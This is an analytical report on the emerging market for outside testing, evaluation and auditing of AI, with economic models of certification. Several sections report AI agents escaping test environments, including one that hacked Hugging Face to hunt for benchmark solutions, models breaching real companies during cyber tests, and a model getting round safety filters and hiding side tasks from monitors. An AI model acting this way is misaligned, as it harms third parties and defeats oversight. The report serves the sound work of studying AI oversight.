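# The market for independent testing, evaluation and verification of AI systems

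## What testing, evaluation, verification and auditing mean

Testing, evaluation and verification (TEV) of artificial intelligence means finding out what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its developer's statements about it are true. Developers do much of this work themselves, but a small number of nonprofit research groups, start-ups, government institutes, and consulting and accounting firms now do it too. This report calls these outside bodies "inspectors". The market consists of the services and tools they provide and the people who might pay for them. Most attention goes to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

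On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". On that wording, a company could keep its promise by hiring either, although auditors and evaluators do different jobs, need different access and can support different conclusions.

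### One claim, five activities

Suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses dangerous biology requests.

Testing is the narrowest way to examine that claim. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a test as a measurement of a defined characteristic by a specified procedure that others can repeat. Here a tester might send the model 1,000 requests for help with dangerous pathogens and count the refusals, using a fixed rule for what qualifies as one. The result is a number, such as 990 refusals.

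Evaluation adds a judgement about what the number means. An evaluator would want to know where the 1,000 requests came from, because direct requests are the easiest to block. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that safeguards which block direct requests may fail against indirect ones, such as a conversation that approaches the subject gradually over many turns. If one request in a hundred gets through, and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A 99% refusal rate might therefore be enough to stop a casually curious user but not a persistent one. However, the ten answers the system gave may contain only textbook microbiology. In that case they give an attacker little uplift, the usual word for how much an AI system raises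 a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. "Refuses dangerous biology requests" isn't specific enough, so the developer would have to commit to something like "the version now on sale declines at least 99% of requests in these listed categories". A verifier could then ask for the developer's logs, rerun the requests, and confirm that the checkpoint the developer tested (a version of the model saved at one point in its training) is the one that customers get. Programmers sometimes use "verification" for a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. NIST considers such proof generally out of reach for large models, so an AI verifier gathers evidence and usually estimates how likely the claim is to be true. Even a true claim may be of little use if the listed categories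 leave out the worst requests.

Validation checks whether a system suits a particular use, so it requires knowledge of the user. A vaccine laboratory might find that the model refuses to answer half of its legitimate questions about weakened viruses. The laboratory would then have bought the wrong product, even though the developer's claim was true. Customers do most of this work.

An audit assesses a system or an organisation against stated criteria, using evidence the auditor has checked. The criteria might come from a regulation or from the developer's own safety policy. For the biology claim, an auditor would want to know who in the company is allowed to switch the safeguard off and for which customers, whether unfavourable results were left out of the published report, and whether staff use a version of the model without the safeguard. She would need records and interviews to establish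 this, because the model's answers cannot show it.

Audits also differ greatly in depth, so the word "audited" means little unless the depth is specified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best practice of January 2026 at level one and judges the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

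People in the field disagree about which of these terms include the others. In NIST's usage, evaluation is the broadest term, verification and validation are evaluations with a particular goal, and testing is one method of evaluation among several. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the broadest term and treat evaluation and verification as separate kinds of assessment. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work that does both with deep, secure access to non-public information. In a contract or statute, the choice of definition can determine what the inspector has to do.

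### Where the vocabulary comes from

The longer abbreviation TEVV, which includes validation, comes from US defence work on autonomous machines. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) came from a working group concerned mainly with unmanned systems. Standard practice was to test every possible state and every range of inputs. This is infeasible for a machine that adapts to its surroundings, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the conditions and their interactions, a problem the group called "state-space explosion". The group treated TEVV results as evidence for a certification board, with a separate official deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Buyers of AI inspection still tend to confuse these steps, but TEVV results do not by themselves imply certification or give anyone authority to operate a system.

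*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) brought the same terms into a US-British exchange on AI. Civilian use followed with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. A developer can follow this recommendation with two teams inside the same company.

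The definitions are not settled. In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing assessments, and invited comments on what the four words mean. NIST's proposed TEVV standard was still a draft outline that month. Even a finished version would be a general framework that prescribes no particular test, since NIST thinks the methods are changing too fast to standardise. An inspector who says a model "passed" is mostly relying on criteria that the inspector or the developer chose.

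### What there is to inspect, and who does it

The biology claim can be true of a model but false of a product built on it. A company that builds a laboratory assistant on the model may add a search tool, its own documents and a separate filter, any of which can weaken or strengthen the refusals. Some evaluators therefore test products. NIST (2025), for example, examines applications built on generative AI in its ARIA evaluations. Others assess the developer's practices as a whole. Brundage and colleagues argue for this because a model can do harm without being sold, for instance if someone steals it or staff use it internally. They use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from an isolated part. They add that developers change their systems so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

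Developers, customers and outside bodies can all evaluate an AI system, but each has a limitation. The developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a good result. The customer knows the intended use but, as NIST points out, lacks the developer's technical insight. An outside body may have no stake in the sale, but Brundage and colleagues find that it often has too little access to assess the risk. One attempted solution is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with almost the same access as an employee.

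Outside inspection began with much narrower systems than today's general-purpose models. In 2020 the hiring company Pymetrics paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit its algorithm, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). They found that it selected men and women, and people of different racial groups, at roughly equal rates, but did not establish that it picked the best candidates. In the terms above, the audit verified a fairness claim but did not validate the product. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring independent bias audits of hiring tools, and firms such as BABL AI and Eticas sold audits of algorithms. When their founders helped launch a professional association in December 2023, Semafor reported that there were only a handful of reputable firms and no established rules for the work. Also in 2023, the nonprofit Alignment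 Research Center examined Anthropic's models and said little about its approach in order to stay impartial. Anthropic later concluded that more disclosure beforehand would have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour. The big accounting firms soon showed interest. In February 2024 EY's technology chief said in Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* that AI audits might resemble bank risk management more than a certifying mark, because he did not know how anyone could technically award one. KPMG was already developing a service to attest to the accuracy of data sets.

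Suppliers have multiplied since, and they sell different things. Three of the best known grew out of nonprofit research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much work models can do on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not set. Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave, and its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. For the biology claim, a developer might prefer SecureBio, a nonprofit that NPR describes as a specialist in models' biological capabilities.

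Among the companies, Vals AI scores models on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance. Irregular tests how well models can hack, and Brundage and colleagues cite its work on OpenAI's GPT-5. Goodfire makes interpretability tools that let researchers study a model's internal computations as well as its answers. Faculty is a British AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture became the first firm to supply embedded evaluators to a frontier developer, under a partnership Anthropic announced in September 2026.

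The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, are government institutes that test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. CAISI also writes guidance for other evaluators, including a draft on automated benchmarks that ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* covers. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of auditing organisations but much less of testing models.

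### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Its members are the companies being assessed, so this classification reflects the buyers' view of the service.

Confirmation is a check on the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, especially where a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. She may instead review the method. For example, if the developer tested its model with questions about laboratory protocols, she would check whether they cover the step that actually stops people from making a biological weapon, or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or she may review the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, looking for places where the developer has treated a failure to find evidence of a danger as evidence that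 there is none. Each approach can miss problems. Reviewing the method won't catch an error in the code that ran the tests, and reviewing documents shows how the company meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they actually work.

To assess robustness, the assessor uses her own methods instead of the developer's. She may run an independent set of tests or an adversarial exercise, in which she tries to get past the model's refusals as an attacker would. If she reaches the same conclusion as the developer, that conclusion is stronger. This work takes time, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field like biology.

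Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company's internal use without assessing any of its claims. This may well make models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to inspection. Confirmation and robustness can give outsiders something to rely on if the findings reach them, but a developer could spend heavily on supplementation without anyone outside learning whether its models' refusals hold. Rising payments to outside experts are therefore weak evidence that outside scrutiny is rising.

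### The seven premises

Buyers sometimes pay for certificates that mean little, so this market could grow on demand alone. The case for growth that also makes AI safer is more demanding, and it rests on seven premises:

1. The hazards of AI fall partly on people outside the companies that build it.
2. Those outsiders cannot judge a developer's safety claims for themselves.
3. Somebody, whether a developer, a customer, an insurer or a government, has reason to pay for an inspection.
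4. Inspectors can stay independent of the companies they inspect, even when those companies pay them.
5. Inspectors can see enough of the model and of the company to support their findings.
6. The tests they run measure what matters for safety once a system is in use.
7. Enough competent inspectors can do the work before the decisions that depend on it.

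## The hazards that create demand for outside inspectors

Outside inspection of AI matters most when AI can hurt people who have no dealings with its developer. A company already has good reason to test a model properly if its faults would harm only the company itself or customers who could easily switch to a rival. In a policy proposal, Anthropic prioritizes catastrophic risks from biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control over a model, along with automated research that could make the other three worse. A catastrophic biological attack with an AI model's help is still a forecast, but AI agents broke into real companies' computers several times in 2026, usually while somebody was testing the agents.

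### Help with biological weapons

A pathogen can reach people who have never used an AI model and who live in countries with no authority over the model's developer. They can't refuse the risk, and no AI company could compensate them after a pandemic.

Testers estimate the danger in several ways. The cheapest is to ask the model a set of biology questions and compare its score with experts' scores. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate how useful it was. In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. Trials are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring how much the model adds to what people can do without it.

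Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

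This is only partly reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes in either group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures favoured the models. For example, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, and the group with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also left out acquiring materials and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, and they warn against reading the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

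The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. A finding of little uplift suits its members. However, the researchers registered the main outcome in advance and judged the samples without knowing which group they came from, so a funder would have had difficulty influencing the result.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often scored even higher alone than when novices used them. They seem to have had useful knowledge that the novices failed to draw out, and Hong and colleagues' evidence suggests that beginners often couldn't apply such knowledge in the lab.

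Developers have to turn evidence like this into a decision. Anthropic uses capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

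In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but decided that it fell short of CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the document of test results released with the model on 1 September, reports the same two conclusions. No expert on Anthropic's panels rated the model's help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist, and the biologists' median score was two out of four. Reviewers found errors of scale, guesses presented as figures, and few new ideas. But Anthropic also reports an exercise in which five teams, each with AI specialists to help, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of the plant-disease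 specialists from those of biologists without that background.

Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices, while Anthropic treats its models as a significant help to people with basic training. Both can be right, because the models were about a year apart and the burden of proof differed. The models in the trial were mostly older than GPT-5, which participants received only for the last two weeks or so. A trial establishes an effect only if the data are strong enough, whereas Anthropic applies its CB-1 safeguards when it can't confidently rule the capability out. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with no effect and also with one large enough to worry biosecurity officials.

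For CB-1, the difference in users explains less than one might expect, because Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate science degree, and most of the trial's participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. Who the users are matters much more for CB-2. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. A trial of beginners therefore reveals little about what a team of specialists could do with the same model.

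Developers need outsiders partly because the relevant expertise is rare. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero out of four. With a panel that small, the result can depend on which experts are chosen. Some of the knowledge, such as what held back past state weapons programmes, is also classified, so a company needs a government's cooperation to use it.

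Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because a finding that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2 would probably have put pressure on it to delay or restrict a product it was about to sell. It restricted some biology capabilities anyway, which counts in its favour, but it ran most of its evaluations in-house and made the final judgement itself. On another hazard, METR (2026), which had access to some unpublished material, reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. This shows that an informed outsider can disagree with a developer's low estimate of risk, though not that the biology verdicts are wrong. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, outside biology testers get different access from different developers, often test only what the company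 chooses, and cannot count on the company to act on what they find. SecureBio does this kind of testing, so it would gain from the federal requirement it proposes.

### Cyber-attack capability

The victims of a cyber-attack are also mostly outsiders. They include the firm whose network fails and anyone who relies on it, such as the patients of a hospital that can't open its records.

Cyber capability is easier to measure than biological capability, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and a tester can repeat the attempt many times. Narrower tests check whether a model can find or exploit a flaw in a piece of software. More demanding tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to progress from a first foothold to a valuable target. The UK AI Security Institute uses one with 32 steps.

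Small gains in reliability matter a lot over that many steps. A model that gets one try at each step and succeeds 90% of the time will finish all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts. At 95% the figure is about 19%, and at 99% about 72%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry and some steps are much harder than others, but they suggest how a model could fail to finish a range for a long time and then, after a modest improvement, finish it regularly. A tester who recorded only complete successes would get little warning of this, which is a good reason to count completed steps as well.

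Developers' own evaluations showed cyber capabilities increasing during 2026. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. The model substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, then less than two months old, on almost all of the cyber evaluations Anthropic published. On 1 September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

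A developer's own tests of a model's cyber capabilities could be biased in either direction. The usual worry is that developers will understate danger, since a low score can spare them from restricting access. But a high score can serve as an advertisement, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is valuable to the people who fix them. Either way, buyers and governments have reason to want an independent measurement.

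Outsiders may also know things that the developer doesn't. Intelligence agencies know about unfixed flaws and hostile states' methods, and they are unlikely to share all of this with a company. This is an argument for government institutes in particular. Banks and power companies know how their systems differ from a simulation.

To find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers often have to weaken its safeguards and then tell it to attack something. If the model can reach systems outside the test environment, it may end up attacking a real target.

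### Agents acting outside their authorisation

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or sending requests over the internet, without a person approving each one. It exceeds its authorisation when it does something its user or developer has not permitted, whether because it misunderstands its instructions, is too persistent or has a concealed aim. This can harm a company that does not know about the agent's test or task.

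Testers typically give an agent a task and some limits, set up the task so that breaking the limits would help complete it, and read the logs. Developers also monitor agents in ordinary use. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal. Even at such a low rate, a company that produced ten million outputs could have hundreds of cases. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

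The best-known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. An agent got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They believe the agent inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them instead of solving the problem it had been given. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, all apparently linked to such benchmarks.

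Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, which had also let METR investigate, called it a "warning shot" on 26 August and attributed it to several models, chiefly an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Testing the version customers would eventually get could not have prevented an attack by a model still inside the company.

The attack may not have been an isolated lapse. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those incidents public. International Business Times UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. The state also cites an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. It says OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but the training run continued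 for another two hours. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. If that is true, it helps defend OpenAI's conduct relative to its rivals, but it is also a reason to inspect all the major labs.

An outsider with access to the logs could check whether 27 or 80 is the better count. Apollo Research, itself an outside evaluator, argues that outsiders can also help detect models that scheme against their developers. Developers know their own training runs far better, but detecting scheming takes different skills and does little to sell the product. Outside evaluators can build those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo adds that this is only practical if such assessments become normal and don't depend on one cooperative developer.

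### When the test causes the harm

Inspectors can also cause the problem. Irregular ran hacking tests for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI later blamed its incidents, in which models attacked real targets, on a misunderstanding with Irregular: the models' instructions described a simulated exercise, but their machines could reach the real internet. These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which the agent escaped on its own.

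OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records, and at the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside companies. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). In mid-September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

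Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the public misread these events as four companies losing control of four models. She attributes them to a single faulty set-up, and so treats them as a failure to manage a supplier rather than evidence of what the models can do. She is right that the events are weak evidence of disobedience, since the models had reason to think they were in an exercise. The Hugging Face attack is much stronger evidence of disobedience. But the models did find and exploit flaws in live systems, so the events are also evidence of their capabilities.

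Four competitors shared one point of failure, which is awkward for the inspection market. Few firms can do this kind of work, so one firm's mistake can spread through most of the industry. Using an outsider also did not ensure that anybody noticed. Google's breaches happened in May, and Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July.

It also didn't ensure that the public was told. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular on 7 August whether anyone else had been affected. A spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. Irregular later said that it had already informed Google by then. Google's breaches became public about six weeks after the spokesperson's answer.

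Freedman and Hadfield, who advocate licensed private inspectors, wrote on 8 August that the public knew of the failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them. They are right that nothing guaranteed disclosure, but Hugging Face had itself announced the intrusion into its systems, and in the other cases an outside tester knew of the failures and left its clients to announce them. An inspector with no duty to report incidents would leave much of the problem they describe unsolved.

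Better containment should make such accidents rarer, and Irregular has said it is preparing a white paper on running cyber tests safely. But accidents may still happen. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### What companies and lawmakers asked for before and after July

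Lawmakers wanted AI testing well before the summer of 2026. California's legislature considered testing requirements in 2025, in bills on discriminatory decisions and on catastrophic events, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, published in October. The article also cites a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey in which about three in four Californians said government should require tests of advanced models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the state assembly, said there was a growing consensus in those years that developers should test AI before release.

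After July the requests extended to what happens inside AI companies. In early August a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face breach. In September California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to have embedded evaluators. That month more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards and suggested that outside evaluators get the same access as a company's own safety staff.

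Developers changed their positions too. On 24 July Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5's overall alignment risk, the risk from a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, as very low. On 1 September it rated the risk for Mythos 5.1 as low, citing the uncertainty created by the recent incidents. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the firms' access can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards and which a test of the finished model would not cover.

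The incidents only partly explain the demand for outside testing. Legislators had been working on testing for at least a year. OpenAI announced its agreements in the same week that California sued it, and linked them to a pledge it had made at the White House. The incidents probably sped up existing demands and directed more of them at unreleased models and the company's own controls.

### Whether the demand lasts

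A sceptic could reply that frightening events often produce hearings and contracts, but the contracts lapse once attention moves on. Catastrophes are rare, so an inspection firm that depends on them would have little work in most years. Some of the evidence fits this view. OpenAI describes its agreements as a first phase, which leaves it free to make the second one smaller. Newsom's experts were to recommend whether to require embedded evaluators, and recommendations are easy to ignore once the news has changed.

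The objection is weakest for agents, because the hazard isn't rare. Even the 27 incidents OpenAI had reported by November are too many to dismiss as freak events, and companies are giving agents more work. Small incidents also leave victims who can complain or sue. In cybersecurity, demand comes from defenders who want to know which model finds the most flaws, as well as from fear.

Demand for biology testing is less secure, because no comparable run of public accidents keeps attention on the hazard and much of the demand comes from thresholds that developers set for themselves and could change. New models do create recurring work. Anthropic published CB-1 and CB-2 verdicts in June, July and September 2026, but it also says it may omit uplift trials and other high-effort studies for models that don't advance the frontier. The steady business may therefore be in cheap automated tests, while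 demand for the expensive trials that come closest to measuring uplift depends on how worried people are that year. The sceptic is probably right about those trials unless a law or a standing fund pays for them.

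## When a developer's own safety claims are not enough

A careless AI developer can say that its model is safe as easily as a careful one can. Economists have studied this kind of problem since 1970, mostly in the markets for used cars, repairs and medical treatment. Their models help explain why a careful developer might pay an outsider to confirm its claims, but they also give reasons to doubt that buyers will learn much from the outsider's certificate.

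### When buyers cannot see quality

The standard example comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The owner of a used car knows better than any buyer whether it is good or a "lemon". Because buyers can't tell the difference, good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep their cars, and most of the cars on sale are lemons.

Akerlof then gives a version in which the market disappears. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so both sides would gain if every car were sold. But at a price p, only people whose cars are worth less than p will sell, and the average car on offer has a quality of p/2. Buyers value that car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price whatever p is, so nobody buys. Akerlof counts these lost sales as part of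 the cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated customers lose.

Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI is prone to the same problem, which economists call adverse selection. Responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious rivals can make similar claims while spending less. This is a theoretical prediction, and AI differs from used cars in two important ways. First, developers are often unsure what their own models can do, as Anthropic was when it could not rule out that a model would give significant help with biological weapons. However, Akerlof's argument holds as long as the seller has a better estimate than the buyer, and a developer at least knows which tests it ran and which results it left out of its report. Second, a car's owner can keep the car instead of selling it, whereas a company that has paid to train a model is unlikely to withdraw it.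 Adverse selection in AI would therefore probably lead careful developers to cut their safety work until it cost no more than their rivals', rather than to close down.

Careful developers may not solve the problem by publishing their evidence, because few buyers of an AI model could check it. In theory, voluntary disclosure spreads through what economists call "unravelling". The best seller discloses its quality, buyers then think worse of everyone who stays silent, and the next-best seller now has a reason to disclose, until only the worst are silent. This depends on buyers being able to check what a seller discloses. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed research on health care, education and finance and concluded that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice.

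Warranties and brand names help in many markets, but Dranove and Jin point out that both have limits. A warranty usually covers a narrow failure, such as a television that stops working, and sellers of professional services rarely offer one because customers can't judge the service even afterwards. Certification by an outsider can partly make up for these limits. In 1894 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an American insurers' body, founded the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories. The bureau tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety, so the makers of good devices could distinguish themselves from inferior competitors.

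### Quality that stays hidden after the sale

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs again, for example, the customer still doesn't know whether the old part was faulty. By contrast, customers can examine a coat before paying for it and judge a restaurant meal after eating it, and they usually find out that a car is a lemon when it breaks down.

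*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert can exploit a customer who knows less: doing too little, doing more than the customer needs, and charging for work that wasn't done. It cites a US Department of Transportation survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. An AI developer could do too little by running only a few easy tests, or claim credit for tests it never ran.

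Some safety properties of a model are credence qualities, which customers can't judge even after using it, but others become apparent with use. Users soon notice that a model invents legal cases or refuses ordinary medical questions. But a law firm that never asks about pathogens won't discover that its model would help somebody make one, and it can infer little from years without a disaster. Suppose a careless developer's model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster, and a careful developer's model has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer has about a 95% chance of going five years without a disaster, compared with 99.5% for the careful one. A customer who began 50% confident that a developer was careful should be only about 51% confident after five years without a disaster.

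Markets for credence goods can sometimes work without outside help. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers have an incentive to behave honestly under a few conditions, one of which is that customers can either verify what the seller did or hold him liable for doing too little. A driver, for example, can check a repair by asking the mechanic to put the old part in the boot of the car. Someone buying an AI system has no equivalent check, but an inspector who can read the developer's test logs could provide one.

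Inspection is a credence good too, so a buyer who can't judge the developer may not be able to judge the inspector either. A client who receives a favourable report can't easily tell how thorough the inspection was. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the quality of AI assurance services on the British market is unclear. Some certifications exist for people who provide these services, but their quality is also hard to establish, and no body accredited by the national accreditation service issues any of them.

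### How good an inspection has to be

A simple example shows what inspection can do for a market like this and how accurate it has to be. Suppose half of developers are careful and spend 70 to produce a safe model, while the other half are careless and spend 10 to produce an unsafe one. Buyers value a safe model at 100 and an unsafe one at 20, but they can't tell which is which, so they pay the expected value.

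Without inspection, buyers pay 60, halfway between the 100 a safe model is worth to them and the 20 an unsafe one is worth. Careful developers would lose 10 on every model at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only unsafe models remain and pay 20. Safe models are no longer made, even though each would be worth 30 more to its buyer than it cost to make.

Now add an inspector who charges a fee of 5. Developers of both types apply. Careful developers always pass, and careless ones pass with probability q, the false-pass rate. Since the two groups are the same size, a certified model has a 1/(1+q) chance of being safe, and it sells for

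20 + 80/(1+q).

If q is 0.25, four in five certified models are safe and the price is 84. A careful developer spends 75, including the fee, so it makes a profit of 9 and stays in business. The price falls to 75 when q is 5/11, or about 0.45. Above that rate, careful developers can't cover their costs and leave the market, as they did without an inspector.

The table adds the profits of careless developers, who can still sell a model for 20 if it fails. It assumes that careful developers stay in the market, but they would not stay long at the rate in the last row.

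| False-pass rate | Price of a certified model | Careful developer's profit | Careless developer's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 92.7 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| 25% | 84.0 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| 40% | 77.1 | 2.1 | 27.9 |
| 50% | 73.3 | −1.7 | 31.7 |

Evidently, an inspection can make many mistakes and still keep careful developers in business. But at a false-pass rate of 25%, careless developers make more than twice as much profit as careful ones. They also earn more than the 10 they would earn without inspection, because they have a one-in-four chance of getting a certificate that careful developers have made valuable. If developers could choose, many would be careless. While half of the market is careful, care is more profitable only if the false-pass rate is below one in seven (about 14%). Below one in sixteen (about 6%), careless developers stop applying because the chance of a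 pass isn't worth the fee.

Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, reach a compatible conclusion in a more general model. They find that a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide high quality, but quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers had full information.

The example makes the inspector look too reliable because it assumes that careful developers always pass. If one in ten fails by mistake and the false-pass rate q is still 0.25, a careful developer's expected profit drops from 9 to about 2. An inspector therefore can't fix a high q simply by failing more models. Inspectors also have difficulty estimating their own q, because the unsafe models they have passed look like safe ones until something goes wrong.

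Inspection can make a market worse. If 80% of developers were careful, buyers would pay 84 with no inspection and nobody would leave. But once certificates exist, buyers may treat any model without one as unsafe. Every developer then has to pay the fee, and the total gain from trade falls by that amount unless inspection persuades some careless developers to change. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification can cause the uncertified part of a market to collapse, and that most of the damage comes from that collapse rather than the cost of certification. The case for inspecting AI on buyers' behalf is therefore stronger if careless developers are common, but buyers are badly placed to know whether they are.

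### What a profit-seeking certifier reveals

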